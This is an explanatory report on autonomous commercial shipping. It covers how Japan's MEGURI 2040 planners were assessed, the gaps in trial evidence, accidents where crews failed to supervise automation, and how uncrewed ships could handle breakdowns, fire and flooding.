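Japan has probably gone furthest in putting this kind of software on ordinary commercial ships. The Nippon Foundation, a charity, launched the MEGURI 2040 programme in 2020 to help with crew shortages and reduce accidents. The four ships in the programme's second stage could enter service as autonomous vessels only after their planners passed the expert assessment that Kokubun describes.

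The tests began with 13 encounters between the ship and one other vessel, and 67 with two others. Four more encounters with a single vessel involved a change of direction. Other scenarios placed the ship near shallow water, in shipping lanes and among fishing boats, or recreated real traffic and past accidents. Yamada explains that ClassNK also uses scenarios based on old radar and AIS records, including a northbound passage through Tokyo Bay.

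A fast simulator connected to each planner calculated the planner's route and 13 measurements, such as the closest distance to another ship, the distance when passing ahead of it, and how sharply the ship turned. Experts from more than one company watched animations of the results. If they couldn't decide whether a manoeuvre was acceptable, they watched it again in a simulator that showed the view from the bridge. The experts needed experience of handling ships in the relevant waters and a qualifying role, such as pilot or maritime instructor.

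A planner failed if it broke the regulations or manoeuvred dangerously. For example, crossing directly behind a fishing boat that might be trawling counted as a failure, because the boat's net could be in the way even if the water looked clear. Kokubun's schedule shows that all eight planners for the four ships passed between August 2025 and March 2026. JSTRA had already extended the project to September 2025 because developers finished the planners later than expected.

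The fast simulator assumed complete and accurate sensor data. This helps the experts judge the planner separately from the sensors, but a planner that chooses a good route around every detected boat can still steer the ship into one that the radar and cameras missed. ClassNK therefore also reviews the sensors and the rest of the system.

The tests may also be too easy on one of the hardest problems, which is responding to another ship that behaves unexpectedly. The assessment chair wanted every basic scenario to include a version in which such a ship forced the autonomous ship into a difficult position. Inspectors from the government and ClassNK wanted to know how experts would make decisions in that situation.

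JSTRA aims to confirm that the software is at least as safe as a person. Kokubun's assessment tests something slightly different, comparing the software's manoeuvres with what experts consider acceptable. Finding out whether a planner does better than an officer would require testing officers in the same encounters, ideally both when fresh and at the end of a long night watch.

### Four ships in service

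The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) describes the four ships:

| Ship | Type | Route | Passed government inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia Dream Seto | Passenger ferry | Shin-Okayama to the island of Shodoshima | December 2025 |
| Genbu | New container ship | Kobe to Tokyo, with stops | January 2026 |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2 | Ro-ro ship, which carries vehicles and trailers | Kushiro to Hitachi | March 2026 |
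| Mikage | Existing container ship | Kobe to Nagoya | March 2026 |

The routes present different problems. The ferry serves a small island, while the Hokuren Maru No. 2 makes a round trip of about 1,600 kilometres that crosses waters with thick fog and many fishing boats. All four ships have begun commercial service with automated navigation functions.

The foundation calls this "Level 4" automation, a term it borrows from self-driving cars for a vehicle that can operate without human intervention in a designated area and under certain conditions. However, the ships still have crews. MLIT's *我が国で初めて「自動運航船」の船舶検査に合格！* (2025), the transport ministry's announcement about the ferry, states that for now seafarers are always aboard, and that they handle radio communication and watch for lights and shapes.

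ClassNK also gave the Genbu a more modest label, the notation "AUTO-Nav2(All)", according to MarineLink's *ClassNK Awards Autonomous Notation to Domestic Container Ship* (2026). Yamada explains that the 2 stands for conditional autonomy under human supervision, and "All" means that the notation covers every phase of a voyage. At level 3, the ship would in principle need no human intervention, although a person could still override the system.

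The Nippon Foundation has described the programme's goal in two ways. Its March 2026 announcement sets a goal of autonomous navigation accounting for half of domestic shipping by 2040, which is compatible with keeping an officer on every bridge. Its *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* describes a goal of making half of the coastal fleet crewless.

Two centres ashore support the ships, a permanent one in Nishinomiya and a mobile one in a trailer. The Japanese shipping company NYK (2026) says that supporting several fully autonomous ships at once is a world first. In 2024 the plan was for a centre to support all four ships at once. *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation*, an article on Nippon.com, reports that the Nishinomiya centre supported two at the public demonstration on 27 March 2026, the Genbu at a pier in Tokyo and the ferry in the Seto Inland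 Sea.

### Ninety-eight percent of a voyage

The best figures on how much the software did by itself come from the programme's first stage, in 2022. The Maritime Executive's *Japanese Autonomous Navigation Project Moves to Second Phase Demonstrations* reports that the container ship Suzaku sailed autonomously for 40 hours, around 98 percent of its demonstration voyage between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay. It made 107 avoidance manoeuvres, about one every 22 minutes, and avoided up to 500 other vessels. The Nippon Foundation (2024) reports that on a 790-kilometre round trip, apparently the same voyage, the system was in use for 97.4 percent of the way out and 99.7 percent of the way back.

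This is good evidence that the software could handle long stretches of busy coastal water. But the remaining 2 percent of the voyage would be about 50 minutes, and its importance depends on why and where people took over. They might have taken over once for a planned 50-minute test, or 50 times for a minute each to prevent accidents. If most of that time fell in the busiest part of Tokyo Bay, people handled the hardest parts of the voyage.

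The percentages may also count manoeuvres that a person checked. MLIT's *システムと人の役割分担と労働負荷について* describes how an officer could spend less time keeping lookout, working out how to avoid other ships and steering, and more time monitoring the system and approving or rejecting its proposals. After rejecting a proposal, the officer would have to do the work in the usual way. If the officer approves a turn, the system still counts as "in use", even if the officer would have stopped a bad one. The number of rejected manoeuvres and the reasons for rejecting them would therefore be more informative than the percentage of time.

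Data from the four ships now in service could help show how well they navigate. MLIT's *MEGURIの４隻の実証運航で検証する事項* lists examples of data to collect, including each ship's track, traffic, visibility, signals, responses to alarms and what the crew were doing. The ministry wants to find out whether the ships could sail without trouble and how the crew's workload changed. Its *第６回「自動運航船検討会」を開催します* (2026) gives 5 August 2026 as the scheduled date for an interim report on workload. Less work for the crew would be valuable in a country short of seafarers, but it wouldn't by itself show that the ships were avoiding other vessels more safely.

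The Nippon Foundation's March 2026 announcement does not report the number of near misses or interventions. Counting near misses would first require a definition. Passing 300 metres from another ship could be routine in a harbour but alarming at sea, so the definition would need to account for where the ships were, how fast they were going and whether either had to turn suddenly.

### Steering and docking precision

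Following a planned line is one of the oldest uses of automation at sea. A current of one knot across a ship's path pushes it sideways by about 31 metres a minute. At 12 knots, the ship has to point about five degrees into the current to stay on its line. A controller can detect the drift within a few metres and correct it all night. But if the satellite position is 50 metres out, the controller will hold the ship precisely on a line 50 metres to one side of the planned one. ClassNK tests this part of the system in simulations that combine planned manoeuvres, from leaving the berth to docking, with external disturbances.

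Docking needs much finer control. The rudder works poorly at low speed, and wind can push a tall ship sideways. Doubling the speed at which the ship touches the quay quadruples the energy of the impact. The angle also matters. On a ship as long as the Genbu, at 134.9 metres, a heading error of one degree puts one end about 2.4 metres closer to the quay than the other.

A draft Japanese procedure for testing automatic berthing and unberthing algorithms, *自動離着桟アルゴリズムの評価手順書*, uses simulations to check how far the ship strays from its planned path, how closely it keeps to its planned speed, and whether it meets the required conditions when it stops. Results from real ships in the same units would allow a direct comparison between the algorithms and pilots or captains.

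The published trial results are mostly limited to success or failure. The Genbu docked and undocked automatically at Tokyo's Harumi Pier in front of reporters in March 2026. MarineLink reported Mitsubishi's statement that, in the first stage, a 222-metre ferry had docked and undocked autonomously, including turning and reversing, and had sailed at up to 26 knots. The ferry's equipment included a sensor system for measuring the distance to the quay (Mitsubishi Shipbuilding and Shin Nihonkai Ferry, 2022).

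These are impressive demonstrations by companies with a reason to publicise them. They show that automatic docking is possible on large ships, but not how close the ships came to their target positions, how much wind the systems can cope with, or how often attempts would succeed.

### Trials elsewhere

Much of the news from other countries has the same problem. Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* describes the Norwegian industry's work on uncrewed vessels that navigate by themselves and notify navigators ashore when they need support. The Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai and the American defence company Anduril reported their first demonstration of an autonomous vessel in October 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*. The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous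 Inland Shipping* reports that an inland container vessel also navigated autonomously through the Port of Rotterdam. A successful demonstration gives little evidence of how often the same system would fail in ordinary operation.

Independent tests would make it easier to compare systems from different companies. MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026) describes one at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. MARIN ran Robosys's software through 55 traffic scenarios from DNV, plus others with dense traffic and fishing boats. It scored the software on safety, predictability and compliance with COLREG, but the article doesn't give the scores. Although the headline uses the word "Validates", the article says that MARIN's test system will be able to validate collision-avoidance software "once mature".

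### Software compared with officers

Software should do better than an officer when the sensors work well and the task is mostly calculation. It can update the closest distance to hundreds of ships every few seconds and detect a slow drift off course, and it can do both equally well at any hour. The Suzaku's 107 manoeuvres suggest that software can also choose and carry out turns in busy traffic, although they are far too few to establish an accident rate.

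Officers still have the advantage when they need to talk to someone or interpret an unusual signal, which is why the Japanese crews kept those jobs. They may also cope better with missing information. In a JSTRA experiment, researchers cut off remote operators' radar, camera images or electronic chart. The operators used what they had left and took about as long to plan how to avoid other ships as when they had everything. However, the experiment measured how long they took to think, so their plans could still have been worse.

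The published trials don't provide enough data on near misses, takeovers and docking errors to say whether software or officers do better. A fair comparison would give both the same encounters in the same simulator, including fog, a wrong AIS position and a ship that ignores the rules. Captains could then judge the tracks without knowing which came from software. At sea, each operator could publish its hours of automated navigation, its closest passing distances, and every time a person took over and why.

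## Why do crews miss the failures of automation they are supposed to watch?

A person has to notice that something is wrong before they can take over from software. Officers on crewed ships have supervised autopilots, satellite receivers and electronic charts for decades. Accident investigators have examined many cases where that supervision failed, and their reports help explain what people miss and why.

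### Royal Majesty: thirty-three hours of drift

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the navigator tested the equipment before departure and found it in perfect order. He then set the autopilot to follow a programmed track and to correct for wind and current using GPS positions.

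About 52 minutes into the voyage, the GPS antenna cable came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. It chirped for about a second and showed "DR" in small type, but nobody noticed. The receiver also marked its output as invalid, but according to an NTSB letter about the accident, the autopilot was not programmed to check for that mark. The autopilot treated the estimates as satellite positions and no longer corrected for drift.

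The autopilot had a safeguard against bad positions. It did its own dead reckoning and, according to another NTSB letter, sounded a loud alarm if the result differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But both positions now came from the same heading and speed readings, so they matched while the ship drifted away from both.

The ship ran aground at about 22:25 the next day, some 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The crew had 33 and a half hours to notice the error, which grew at an average of half a knot, or about 16 metres a minute. At that rate, comparing the ship's assumed position with an accurate, independent one would have revealed a 200-metre error after about 13 minutes.

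They did have an independent source. Loran-C, a system that used radio stations ashore, could differ from GPS by up to a mile near Bermuda, but normally by only about 500 metres near the American coast. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, always from GPS, and treated Loran-C as a backup. On the last evening they had several other chances to discover the error:

| Time | What there was to notice | What the officer on watch did |
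|---|---|---|
| 17:00 and 18:00 | Loran-C gave a different position from GPS | Compared the two, by his account found them about a mile apart, and continued to use GPS |
| 18:45 to 19:20 | A radar target appeared where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but glare hid it from view | Told the master that the ship had passed the buoy |
| From about 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights | Acknowledged the reports and took no action |
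| 21:45 | The next buoy had not appeared | Told the master that he had seen it |
| Shortly before grounding | A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead | Acknowledged the report and took no action |

The chief officer's one-mile difference is hard to believe. If the drift was steady, the ship was already about 14 miles off its track at 17:00. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, testified that he had not seen the second buoy. GPS showed the ship on track, so he assumed it had passed the buoy and the radar had not detected the buoy.

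The master asked about the first buoy three times and came to the bridge repeatedly to check the ship's progress. But he checked it on a paper chart where officers had plotted GPS positions, and on a radar display whose map overlay used the same positions, so his checks could not reveal the GPS error. Nobody told him about the lights, either.

Two other settings hid the danger. The second officer had reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to six. When someone increased it after the grounding, the coast of Nantucket appeared about ten miles away, as Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal* recounts. The crew had also left the shallow-water alarm set to zero metres below the keel. According to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, the alarm would have sounded over shoals the ship crossed earlier if it had been at the proper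 setting of three metres.

Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. It also blamed the cruise line's training and the design of the bridge system.

### HMNZS Manawanui: five minutes from a reef

On 5 October 2024 the New Zealand navy's survey ship Manawanui was mapping a reef off Samoa with 75 people aboard. According to DCN, a shipping news service, the crew were preparing to turn to starboard at around 18:15, when the ship was half a nautical mile from the reef and heading towards it at six knots. At that speed it would reach the reef in about five minutes.

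HMNZS Manawanui steered with azimuth thrusters, propellers that swivel to push in any direction. gCaptain's *Loss of New Zealand Navy Ship Linked to Training Deficiencies, Autopilot Confusion* explains that when the crew moved the thruster controls, the ship held its heading because the autopilot was still engaged. NZDF's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), the defence force's summary of the first findings, states that the crew did not realise this and thought the thruster controls had failed. The standard procedure for such a failure includes checking that the ship is under manual control. The inquiry found that the crew had apparently not checked this.

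The NZ Herald reports that the ship hit the reef at 11 knots and travelled another 365 metres, grounding several times. The crew needed ten minutes to regain full control of the propulsion, which they did by disengaging the autopilot. gCaptain's *Autopilot Oversight* puts the whole sequence at 12 minutes. The ship sank the next day, after everyone had got off.

Unlike the officers on the Royal Majesty, this crew saw at once that something was wrong, because the ship would not turn. They wrongly concluded that the thruster controls had failed, and nothing in the next few minutes contradicted them, because a ship on autopilot also fails to turn when the crew moves the levers. If the levers still changed the power, as the rise in speed from 6 to 11 knots suggests, trying harder to turn would only have moved the ship toward the reef faster.

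This was more than one officer's mistake. The navy's chief said the people on the bridge included the officer controlling the ship, a second officer supervising the first, and the commanding officer. The final inquiry found 12 contributing factors in addition to the direct causes, according to NZDF's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025). The Royal New Zealand Navy's *Court of Inquiry* report explains that the court chose not to look for a single "root cause" because that could have narrowed its attention to one or two causes when many had interacted.

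### NCL Salten: asleep in daylight

The 135-metre container ship NCL Salten left Averøy in Norway for Orkanger, in the Trondheim fjord, on the night of 21 to 22 May 2025 with 16 people aboard. The second officer took over the watch from the master at midnight. At 05:06 the ship ran ashore, according to *Kapteinen erkjenner straffskyld for grunnstøtingen i Trondheim* (2026), a report by Norway's public broadcaster, NRK. The ship stopped a few metres from a house and set off a landslide, but nobody aboard was injured.

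The second officer has admitted that he fell asleep. The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025) reports that the ship's recorded track shows it missed a turn in the fjord and went straight on at 16 knots. A lookout had been on the bridge earlier. A forum post, *Ship aground in garden near Trondheim, Norway*, says that he left at about 04:20, shortly after sunrise. If that time is right, the officer was alone for the last 46 minutes before the grounding. International rules allow an officer to be the only lookout in clear daylight, so the lookout's absence may have been legal. Marine Link's *Cargo Ship Crashes Into Front Garden of Norwegian House* (2025) reports that a man living nearby noticed the ship heading for the shore.

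The bridge watch alarm is meant to detect when the officer on watch has stopped responding. The officer has to reset it every 3 to 12 minutes, depending on the setting. If they don't, a light flashes. After 15 seconds an alarm sounds on the bridge, and after another 15 it sounds in the master's or another officer's cabin.

The alarm on the NCL Salten was never switched on. Levold (2026) reports the judgment against the master in *Kapteinen på «NCL Salten» dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtinga*. The master had taken the alarm's key with him when he went off watch, so nobody else could activate it. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kapteinen dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset* reports that he told the court he had forgotten the alarm because he was dealing with a problem with the ship's cargo and draught. The court gave him a suspended sentence of 30 days.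 In August 2026 the second officer was still awaiting trial and denied negligence.

The Norwegian Maritime Authority said the alarm might have prevented the grounding. The master's lawyer argued that the ship could have run aground anyway because of its speed, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Grunnstøtingen på Byneset*. At 16 knots, the ship would have covered about 1.6 kilometres between the officer's last response and the bridge alarm at the shortest setting, and about six kilometres at the longest. The lawyer's argument is plausible if the officer fell asleep just before the turn and the alarm had a long interval. If he had been asleep for a quarter of an hour by the time of the turn, the alarm would have sounded before it at any setting.

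Apart from where the ship stopped, the NCL Salten case is not unusual. The officer on the cargo ship BBC Marmara was also alone and asleep, with the watch alarm disabled, when the ship ran aground off Scotland in 2021, according to Marine Industry News' *Cargo ship grounded after ‘drunk’ watch officer fell asleep*. The *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025), from Malta's Marine Safety Investigation Unit, describes a chief officer who dozed off at about 05:05 in Danish waters after sending the only other person on the bridge to do a routine safety check. That ship narrowly avoided grounding.

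### The jobs that automation leaves behind

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of this in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they can only automate the parts they understand well enough. They leave the rest to the same people, who mostly have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

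Bainbridge argued that people are badly prepared both to monitor automation and to take over when it fails. Experiments on vigilance had found that even motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and operators need them when something unusual has gone wrong. They also need to know what the system has been doing, which someone controlling it by hand would already know. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at handling failures.

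**Mode confusion** happens when a person thinks a system is in one mode but it is in another. The crew of the Manawanui thought they were steering by hand. On the Royal Majesty, the GPS receiver had entered a mode without its users knowing, and the numbers it produced looked just like real positions. In both cases the equipment worked as designed for the mode it was in, so an officer looking for a breakdown would have been looking for the wrong thing.

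**Overreliance** means trusting an automated result more than it deserves. It often begins as a reasonable habit. GPS on the Royal Majesty had presumably been right on almost every earlier voyage, and an officer who doubted it every hour would have wasted a lot of time. The habit became harmful when the officers used the GPS position to interpret everything else. They assumed the radar target was the buoy because GPS put the ship next to it, and the target then seemed to confirm the GPS position.

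**Falling vigilance** is harder to separate from plain tiredness. The NCL Salten's officer was asleep, while vigilance experiments concern people who are awake. But a dull task makes it easier for a tired person to fall asleep, and when a ship steers itself, its course doesn't show that they have. Before autopilots, the ship would soon have wandered if the helmsman nodded off. Automation isn't a necessary part of the problem, though. New Zealand's TAIC found it virtually certain that a fatigued master in sole charge fell asleep at the helm of a cruise vessel in Doubtful Sound in January 2024 (*Fatigue led cruise vessel impacting Doubtful Sound mountainside*).

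The three accidents are weaker evidence for **loss of practice**. The Manawanui inquiry found deficiencies in training, which suggests that some of the crew had never fully learned the skills, rather than losing them through automation. Simulator exercises come closer to testing the idea. When satellite positioning fails in these exercises, officers of every rank become much more likely to run aground, even though they could still get a position from the radar.

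### Electronic charts and too many alarms

Most officers now navigate with an electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS), which shows the ship's position moving across a digital chart and warns of dangers ahead. British and Danish accident investigators studied how officers use it on ordinary voyages. They interviewed 155 users and observed voyages on 31 ships in European waters between February and July 2018, according to *Collaborative study on the application and usability of ECDIS published*, from the UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB).

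In *ECDIS application and usability*, published by the Danish board DMAIB, users regarded the live position as the system's biggest contribution to safety. They also told investigators about disabled alarms and unsuitable safety settings. Some officers took AIS data at face value when judging the risk of collision. The data were usually right, and over time these officers lost sight of where the data came from. One officer on a cruise ship said, "Probably everyone uses AIS more than they should."

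An officer can have good reasons for disabling an alarm. Suppose a ship needs 7 metres of water to float and its officer wants a warning of any water shallower than 11 metres. An electronic chart system (ECDIS) can usually draw its safety line only along depth contours already in the chart. If the chart has contours at 10 and 20 metres, the system uses the deeper one. In a channel 15 metres deep, the ship has 8 metres of water under its keel, yet the system treats the whole channel as unsafe. After an hour of such warnings, many officers would switch them off, and they would then get no warning of a real shoal.

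In DMAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS*, the heads of the two agencies describe a significant mismatch between what designers and standards intended and how officers use the system. They had seen it repeatedly in groundings since 2008. The study can't show how common each habit is, because the investigators relied mainly on interviews and did not sample the world's fleet at random. But they interviewed officers on ships that had not had an accident, so these habits are not limited to crews who run aground.

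### Remove the person, or give them a better job?

These accidents could be an argument for relying less on people. An article on "digital watchkeepers" in Marine Link's *Marine Accident Investigation News* (2026) cites the British agency as saying that significant collisions between merchant ships show no sign of declining. The article promotes software sold by Robosys and presents it as a tool for bridge teams rather than a replacement for them.

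The NCL Salten case is the best support for this reading. The ship had to make a known turn in clear weather, and its equipment faced no unusual conditions. Software that followed the planned route and controlled the rudder would very probably have made the turn. A simple program could also have done better than the Royal Majesty's second officer. It could have raised the alarm hours before the grounding by comparing GPS with Loran-C, or measured depths with charted ones.

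With the same equipment and no one aboard, the Royal Majesty's autopilot would still have steered it onto the shoal. The autopilot's designers had built in a check for bad positions, but it failed because both of the positions it compared came from the same data. The lookouts were among the few parts of the system that did not depend on GPS, and they reported what they saw.

Basic automation can keep a boat moving after the only person aboard is gone. In February 2025 a fisherman working alone on the Ingun fell into a Norwegian fjord and died. The boat held its course and speed for almost two hours and then ran aground, according to the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (NSIA, 2026). The Ingun was a small fishing boat, not an autonomous ship, but the NCL Salten's steering was no more able to respond to land ahead.

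The argument for better design is that some of the missing features were small. The Manawanui's controls could have sounded a warning when someone moved the levers with the autopilot engaged, or handed control back at once, as a car's cruise control does when the driver brakes. A watch alarm that started automatically whenever the ship was under way would not have depended on a busy master remembering to turn it on. The Royal Majesty's autopilot needed to read a mark that the GPS receiver was already sending. Each change would have helped the crew, and software on an uncrewed ship would need the last one just as much.

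Reminding crews of their duty to keep a proper watch looks weaker by comparison, because the officers in all three accidents already had that duty. The NTSB gave such a reminder after a later accident, correctly writing that using an autopilot does not relieve the operator of this duty.

Keeping crews engaged is a better idea, but its value depends on what they do. The Royal Majesty's officers plotted a position every hour, but they took each one from GPS, so the plotting gave them no new information and may have made them more confident. Plotting every other position from radar or Loran-C would have taken little more effort and could have exposed the error. Extra people don't guarantee an independent check either, as the Manawanui's supervised bridge shows.

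Crews do catch some failures. In June 2017 the master of a tanker off the Russian port of Novorossiysk saw that GPS placed the ship at an airport some 30 kilometres away. As *New Scientist* reported that August, he checked his equipment and contacted nearby ships, and found that at least 20 had the same problem, probably because someone was broadcasting false satellite signals. An airport was an obviously wrong position for a ship, so he had an easier task than the officers on the Royal Majesty, whose displayed position was wrong by a little more each hour and always looked plausible.

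That contrast may be more informative about supervision than the accidents alone, although a handful of cases is too few to estimate a rate, especially since crews' successes are seldom reported. The cases suggest that people catch errors that conflict with something they can see for themselves and tend to miss those that fit the display. Moving the watch ashore could make this worse. An operator there would have seen the Royal Majesty displayed exactly on its track, and could not have seen the yellow light that was ignored on board unless the ship also sent camera images.

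## What happens when something breaks or burns and nobody is aboard?

When a ship's crew notices a failure, someone can close a valve, replace a broken part or wedge timber against a leaking hull. On an uncrewed ship, built-in equipment has to do that work, or the damage goes unrepaired until people arrive.

The Mayflower Autonomous Ship, an uncrewed research vessel, lost full power on the evening of 17 June 2021, on the third day of an attempted Atlantic crossing. IBM's *The Mayflower Autonomous Ship Project* (2021), the project's own account, explains that a flexible metal coupling between the generator and its exhaust had fractured. The weather was too bad for the solar panels to make up for the lost power. The support team ashore concluded that nobody could repair the fault remotely and ordered the ship home. It ran for 30 hours, slowed to about 3 knots and then loitered to save electricity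 for its communications and cameras. A support boat reached it on 19 June.

The project's director, Brett Phaneuf, told Fortune (2021), "Boats always break, so our boat broke—but not the A.I. part." That is a fair defence of the software, which the team updated by satellite during the recovery. However, they could not replace the coupling remotely.

### Fifty hazards on a short crossing

The European agency EMSA paid for a study of what else could go wrong. The first part covered small crews and bridges left empty for long periods, according to EMSA's project overview, *SAFEMASS*. For the second part, Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud (2020), in *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS*, imagined three identical uncrewed 80-metre container ships on the five-hour crossing between Gothenburg, Sweden, and Frederikshavn, Denmark. One bridge operator and one engine operator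 supervise all three from shore.

In October 2019, experts spent two days going through situations on this route and asking how each step could fail. Most of the 50 entries in their log concern the operators, who might fall asleep, become ill, mix up two ships, or steer one ship while neglecting the others. Only the last six deal with damage, fire, rescue and breakdowns.

The study doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, because there were no data to support an estimate. Nearly every entry has the same worst case, a major accident, so readers can't use the log to decide which hazards to tackle first. Five of the eight listed participants worked for DNV GL, the classification society that ran the study, and the detailed follow-up covered only collisions. The scenario also assumed a stable, fast satellite link that did not yet exist, which makes it a poor guide to how often ships would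 lose contact.

Its design principles are more useful. A fault that designers expect more than once a year shouldn't interrupt normal operation. For rarer faults, the ship needs a ranked list of "minimum risk conditions", similar to the fallback states in the MASS Code. If the ship can't enter the first, it tries the next. It should have at least two available in busy waters, and it should normally be able to stay in the last condition on the list indefinitely.

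### When the engine stops

An engineer aboard can clean a blocked fuel filter, bypass a faulty sensor or open a jammed valve by hand. On a ship without an engineer, the main substitute for these repairs is a spare machine that starts automatically. The SAFEMASS ships have four diesel generators and two main propellers, and can keep moving with one of each. In the MASS Code, IMO also calls for backup functions in machinery and electrical systems, with enough power to keep the ship in its fallback states.

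A backup machine helps less than it seems to if one cause can stop both it and the main one. Suppose each of two generators has a 2 percent chance of failing during a voyage. If the failures are unrelated, both generators will fail on one voyage in 2,500. But if a tenth of each generator's failures come from something that stops both, such as dirty fuel, both will fail on about one voyage in 430. A crew is especially valuable when both fail, because engineers can sometimes fix a problem that the designers did not expect.

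A ship without power may still be able to anchor. The Code requires anchoring equipment that software or a remote operator can activate during a fallback state or an emergency. It also requires emergency towing gear that they can activate in the same situations, unless there is another quick way to deploy it.

Engineers aboard don't always prevent an accident when machinery fails. MAIB's *current investigations*, a list from Britain's accident investigators, includes the cargo ferry Mazarine, whose main engine shut down before it tore its hull on Wolf Rock, off Cornwall. The passenger ferry Pentalina ran aground in Orkney in 2023 after a machinery failure. Like other accident records, the list leaves out breakdowns that engineers fixed in time.

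### Small repairs a long way from port

The Mayflower's operator told Professional Mariner that a "small, commercially available component" had stopped the vessel. An engineer aboard might have patched the part or fitted a spare.

Owners can reduce the need for such repairs by choosing designs with fewer parts that need attention. An electric motor, for example, has no fuel filters or injectors. Owners can also install sensors that detect wear, since a failing bearing often vibrates more and runs hotter before it seizes. Other work can wait until the ship reaches port.

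These measures all have drawbacks. Batteries limit a ship's range, and a temperature sensor may give no warning that metal is about to crack. Leaving work until the ship is in port means longer stays and requires technicians at every port of call. The Code also requires protection for those technicians, because software or a remote operator might start machinery while they are working on it.

The longer the voyage, the more likely the ship is to develop a fault that needs human hands. Suppose such faults occur once every ten days on average, at random times. On a five-hour crossing like the SAFEMASS route, the chance of at least one is about 2 percent. On a 20-day ocean passage it is 86 percent. To get the ocean passage down to 2 percent, these faults would have to be about 96 times rarer, or one every two and a half years. This is a strong reason to start with ferries and short coastal routes.

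The Mayflower's second attempt, planned to take three weeks, shows the same problem. According to *AI AI, Captain! Mayflower AI Ship Crosses the Atlantic Ocean*, it took more than two months, including unplanned stops in the Azores and Nova Scotia for generator and battery faults.

The Code's maintenance chapter requires qualified people, aboard or ashore, to monitor faults, find their causes and correct them. An engineer ashore can restart a computer or switch to another pump, but if a coupling breaks in mid-ocean, the only way to correct the fault may be to send a boat.

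### Fire in an empty engine room

When a smoke detector goes off on a crewed ship, somebody usually goes to look. The crew then close doors and ventilation, cool the surrounding steel with hoses, and may go in with breathing apparatus. They can also fill an engine room with carbon dioxide, but they have to account for everyone first, because the gas can kill anyone still inside.

With nobody aboard, the system can release fire-suppressing gas at once, without waiting for a head count. The time saved could save the ship. Fire engineers often assume that the heat from a new fire grows with the square of time, at least until it runs short of air or fuel, so a fire would give off 25 times as much heat after ten minutes as after two. Designers can also leave out the galley, laundry and cabins, where some fires start.

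But carbon dioxide also stops a diesel engine that draws its air from the same room, so putting out the fire can leave the ship adrift. Many ships carry only enough gas for one full release. If air leaks back in and hot metal reignites the fuel, there may be no gas left. A false alarm that triggers the release could also leave an undamaged ship adrift.

The two possible mistakes, according to Øie and colleagues, are responding late because nobody can confirm the fire and fighting a fire that doesn't exist. The Code therefore requires independent means of detecting and confirming a fire. A smoke detector and a heat-sensing camera might meet this requirement. Operators also need to be able to control each extinguishing system remotely and monitor the temperature in neighbouring spaces.

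The Code also limits how much control the ship may lose. A fire in one compartment with no direct link to the ship's control must not cause a loss of control or force the ship into a fallback state. If the compartment has such a link, the ship must stay under control or enter a fallback state. This is hard to achieve if all the control cables run through one room.

Extinguishing gas works best in a closed space where nothing shields the flames. It may not reach the inside of a sealed container, and it does little to cool a large lithium battery that is generating its own heat. The Charlotte Maersk's crew opened burning containers, but on an uncrewed ship outside firefighters would have to do this. The Code requires ways to send them information and stay in contact, but in mid-ocean they could be days away.

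### Water coming in and cargo coming loose

On 7 January 2026 a Stena Line ferry struck a terminal at Holyhead in Wales, and about 500 tonnes of water flooded its starboard engine room. Baird Maritime's *UK MAIB closes probe into Stena Line ferry hull breach at Holyhead* reports that the crew shored up the damaged hull, pumped out water and moved ballast to make the ship lean to port. They got all the passengers and vehicles off, and after temporary repairs the ferry sailed to dry dock under its own power.

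Remotely operated pumps and valves could have done the pumping and moved the ballast. Shoring, which means bracing or plugging the damage from inside, has no established remote substitute. A standard formula for water entering through a hole shows why it matters:

flow = 0.6 × area × √(2 × gravity × depth)

A hole 10 centimetres square, four metres below the waterline, lets in about 190 cubic metres of water an hour. A pump that can remove 200 cubic metres an hour just keeps up. A hole 20 centimetres square lets in about 770 cubic metres an hour, so the compartment fills despite the pump. A crew that blocks three-quarters of the larger hole brings the flow back within the pump's capacity. With nobody aboard to do this, an uncrewed ship needs bigger pumps or smaller compartments. It can have fewer openings between compartments, since nobody has to walk through them.

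Under the Code, software must continuously calculate the ship's stability, report which spaces have flooded and suggest what to do. The software needs good sensors to do this. SAFEMASS warns that operators ashore would not hear or feel a grounding, and proposes detectors for flooding, sound and vibration.

Having a crew aboard does not always save a damaged vessel. In October 2022 the fishing vessel Guiding Star flooded after a collision with another trawler. According to MAIB's *Collision between pair trawlers Guiding Light and Guiding Star* (2024), the crew tried to pump out the water but failed, and the boat sank about an hour later. The eight people aboard got into a liferaft, which capsized. An uncrewed vessel with the same damage would probably have sunk too, but with no crew aboard to be put in danger.

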